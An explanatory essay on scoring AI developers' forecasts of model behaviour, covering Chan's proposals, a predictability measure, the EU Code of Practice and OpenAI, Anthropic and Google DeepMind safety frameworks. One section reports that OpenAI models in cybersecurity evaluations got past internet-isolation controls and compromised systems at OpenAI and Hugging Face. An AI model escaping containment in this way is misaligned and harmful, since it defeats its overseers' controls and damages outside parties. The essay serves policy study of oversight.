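As remedies, Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning along with its numbers and looking for consistent overestimation across several evaluations. A regulator could also use a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily but is still proper, meaning that honest forecasts earn the best expected score. Wu and Hilton used a rule like this for rare outputs. The regulator could then apply its caution when deciding what to require, for example by requiring extra safeguards whenever the forecast is above 5%.

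### Whether more tests would be simpler

Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer who doubts its first tests could instead run a wider range of them. If the model also appears safe in those, the developer may be justified in releasing it, even if some results were surprising. Prediction accuracy may also differ little between developers. If they all predict badly, a regulator learns little by examining each company separately.

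These doubts matter most for behaviour that is common and easy to test. When no practical test can cover the conditions in which a model will be used, the decision to release it depends on extrapolation, and past predictions are the main evidence of whether the extrapolation works. A developer that already plans to run more tests can write down the results it expects beforehand with almost no extra effort. Chan recommends starting with internal trials of this kind, where the stakes are low.

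### Predictability as a measured property

Chan's procedure grades the forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes measuring the AI system itself, by asking how well anyone with given resources could predict where it will succeed. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as

minimum, over all predictors in *F*, of the expected value of *S*(prediction, outcome)

*S* is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. *F* is a family of prediction methods with a fixed budget of resources such as data and computing power. The outcome can be whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or any other measurable result.

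The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. The first system's performance depends on how winding the road is, and the second's depends on the fog. The next two depend on both, and the last two follow no pattern that a simple formula can capture. Despite the equal averages, a passenger who knows the route and the weather can tell when to trust the first four.

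The paper gives a real example from Zhou and colleagues, who used versions of GPT-3 to reformat data. They trained a small separate model to predict which tasks GPT-3 would fail. Skipping every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 55.2% on all tasks.

The paper argues that developers should put predictability before performance. Predictability can't be the only goal, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum ran into a version of this problem when training for accurate forecasts made their model leak its password more often. Chance also limits how accurate forecasts can be. If an outcome has a true probability of 70%, even the best predictor has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

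Using this measure in regulation would be harder than the definition suggests, because the result depends on *F*. A better forecasting method can make an unchanged system more predictable, so any published figure would have to come with the methods and budget used. Figures from two companies could not be compared if each company chose its own methods and budget.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

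Some developers have already agreed to forecast. The European Commission describes the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models.

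A developer that signs the Code must define measurable tiers of model capability for the main large-scale risks. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers. The developer must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

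The format of an estimate largely determines whether anyone can score it. Suppose a developer gives a 30% chance that a model will pass its next tier by the end of 2026 and a 70% chance by the end of 2027. If a model passes the tier in March 2027, each forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.09. A range with no probability, such as "2026 to 2029", can be wrong only if the event falls outside it, and a cautious developer can make the range as wide as it likes.

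The developer must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, which contains the estimate, within five business days of approving the framework. It doesn't have to publish the estimate. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safety or security measures.

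The developer is also the main observer of the outcome, since it tests its own models against tiers it defined. But after release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Office also wants more data on models' real-world behaviour. In July 2026 it discussed with signatories how such data could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

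None of the Code's measures requires anyone to score the estimate. The closest is a requirement that safety margins allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can't know that accuracy without comparing old assessments with what happened, but the Code specifies no score or baseline for doing so. A developer must also review its framework at least every 12 months and log what it changed and why, so the log should include a change in an estimate from 2028 to 2027, for example.

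The Code also calls for a shorter-range forecast. In each model's report, the developer describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how the capabilities and tendencies of future models may differ. It must usually update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office will therefore often learn the outcome at about the time the forecast period ends, and could score the forecast itself. But the description need only be "high-level", and under the Code the AI Office will treat information about future plans as subject to change.

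Estimates of harm can be even vaguer. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "moderate" unless the developer also says how often it expects moderate risks to lead to harm.

METR (2025) published a sample framework to help companies follow the Code. It includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers, and another copy of the sample has a heading for current forecasts. A common template could make companies' estimates easier to compare if the companies also define their tiers similarly.

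### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its safety framework under the Code and the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. As a summary, it may leave out commercially sensitive estimates that the AI Office receives. OpenAI says the foundation of its approach remains a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company began revising that framework in August 2026.

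That month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The warning was useful, but a forecast that something "may" happen can't turn out wrong. A probability could have been scored, and major training decisions depended on the judgement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and was holding back its largest planned run.

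Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and promises to "openly grade" the company's progress towards them. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. The goals are plans rather than forecasts of how a model will behave. Anthropic sets them, largely controls whether it meets them, and grades its own progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

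The same policy uses a forecast to define one of its thresholds, for AI systems that automate AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as good, for a combined gain of a factor of 9. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or a factor of 81.

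The normal rate is difficult to establish. Progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In an invented example, if the company expects 14 points a year on some index and the fastest past rate was 15, the threshold is 30. If the company later decides that it should have expected 18, the threshold rises to 36. Recording the expected rate in advance, with a date, would prevent this kind of later revision.

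The answer could soon depend on the exact baseline. METR estimates the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models at a factor of 1.9, already close to double, although its baseline is not quite the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that someone has crossed a threshold, so an outsider forecasting the date would not know exactly what to predict.

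The policy also requires Risk Reports, which assess Anthropic's models at the time of publication. GovAI says they are due every three to six months. Anthropic publishes them with some redactions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review. The reports would be a convenient place to score earlier forecasts because they are regular and can be reviewed by outsiders.

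For Google DeepMind, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe an implicit forecast. They examined its 2024 safety framework together with early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and concluded that all three companies planned to watch for "precursor" abilities, which should appear before a dangerous one. If a model shows a precursor, the company stops until it has suitable precautions. (Google DeepMind has also obtained explicit forecasts of its own test results, from the Swift Centre.)

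A plan that treats precursor abilities as warning signs works only if the dangerous ability arrives much later than the precursor. Suppose a company tests its models each time compute has grown fourfold, but the dangerous ability appears after compute has grown only threefold from the point where the precursor appeared. Both could then appear between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting how large this gap will be, or even whether there will be one.

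Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the reviewers were not convinced. Barnett and Thiergart also believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so their rule would probably halt much frontier development immediately. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without a halt, because reviewers could turn some of them into forecasts with specific dates.

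### The Hugging Face incident

During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

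One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed content from that model concerned ordinary conversations, so they can't be scored against the incident. In its first statement afterwards, OpenAI wrote that it expected such incidents to "become more commonplace". To check that prediction, someone would have to define an incident and choose a period for counting them. It might be more useful for a developer to forecast the share of evaluation runs in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to record that forecast before the runs begin.

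### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Commercial secrecy is one reason to keep forecasts private, and the Code recognises it. Competitors could learn something about a company's plans from its estimate of when it will pass its next risk tier. A developer can still have its forecast scored by filing it privately with a regulator and releasing it once the model is public, when most of the information has lost its commercial value. The copies that go to the AI Office could serve as these private filings.

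Some forecasts could also help attackers. The Code lets developers omit details from their public summaries if publishing them would weaken their safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold assumptions that might alert malicious actors to new threats.

Liability can discourage companies from publishing forecasts or encourage them to do so. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a company can be liable for damage when a different decision would have avoided a foreseeable risk. A published forecast of a 5% chance of serious harm would be evidence that the company foresaw it. But according to the paper, the test is whether any diligent method could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers predicted. If courts apply that test, a company gains little by not forecasting, and a careful forecast could help it identify the risk in time.

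The main reason to publish forecasts is to gain credibility. Chan argues that a developer's safety claims deserve less trust if it predicts its own model's test results badly, and good predictions should likewise increase trust. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting future models' capabilities. Marin and OpenAI have since begun to build records of forecasting training loss and everyday misbehaviour, but these provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which would leave little time to build a record.

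A company that publishes forecasts exposes its mistakes, a risk that competitors avoid by publishing none. Anthropic describes a similar problem with burdensome safeguards, which it says it can't commit to alone if competitors go without them. Publishing a forecast is much less of a burden than pausing development, so a company has less reason to wait for the others. A rule that applied to every developer would still help, because readers could then compare companies' errors.
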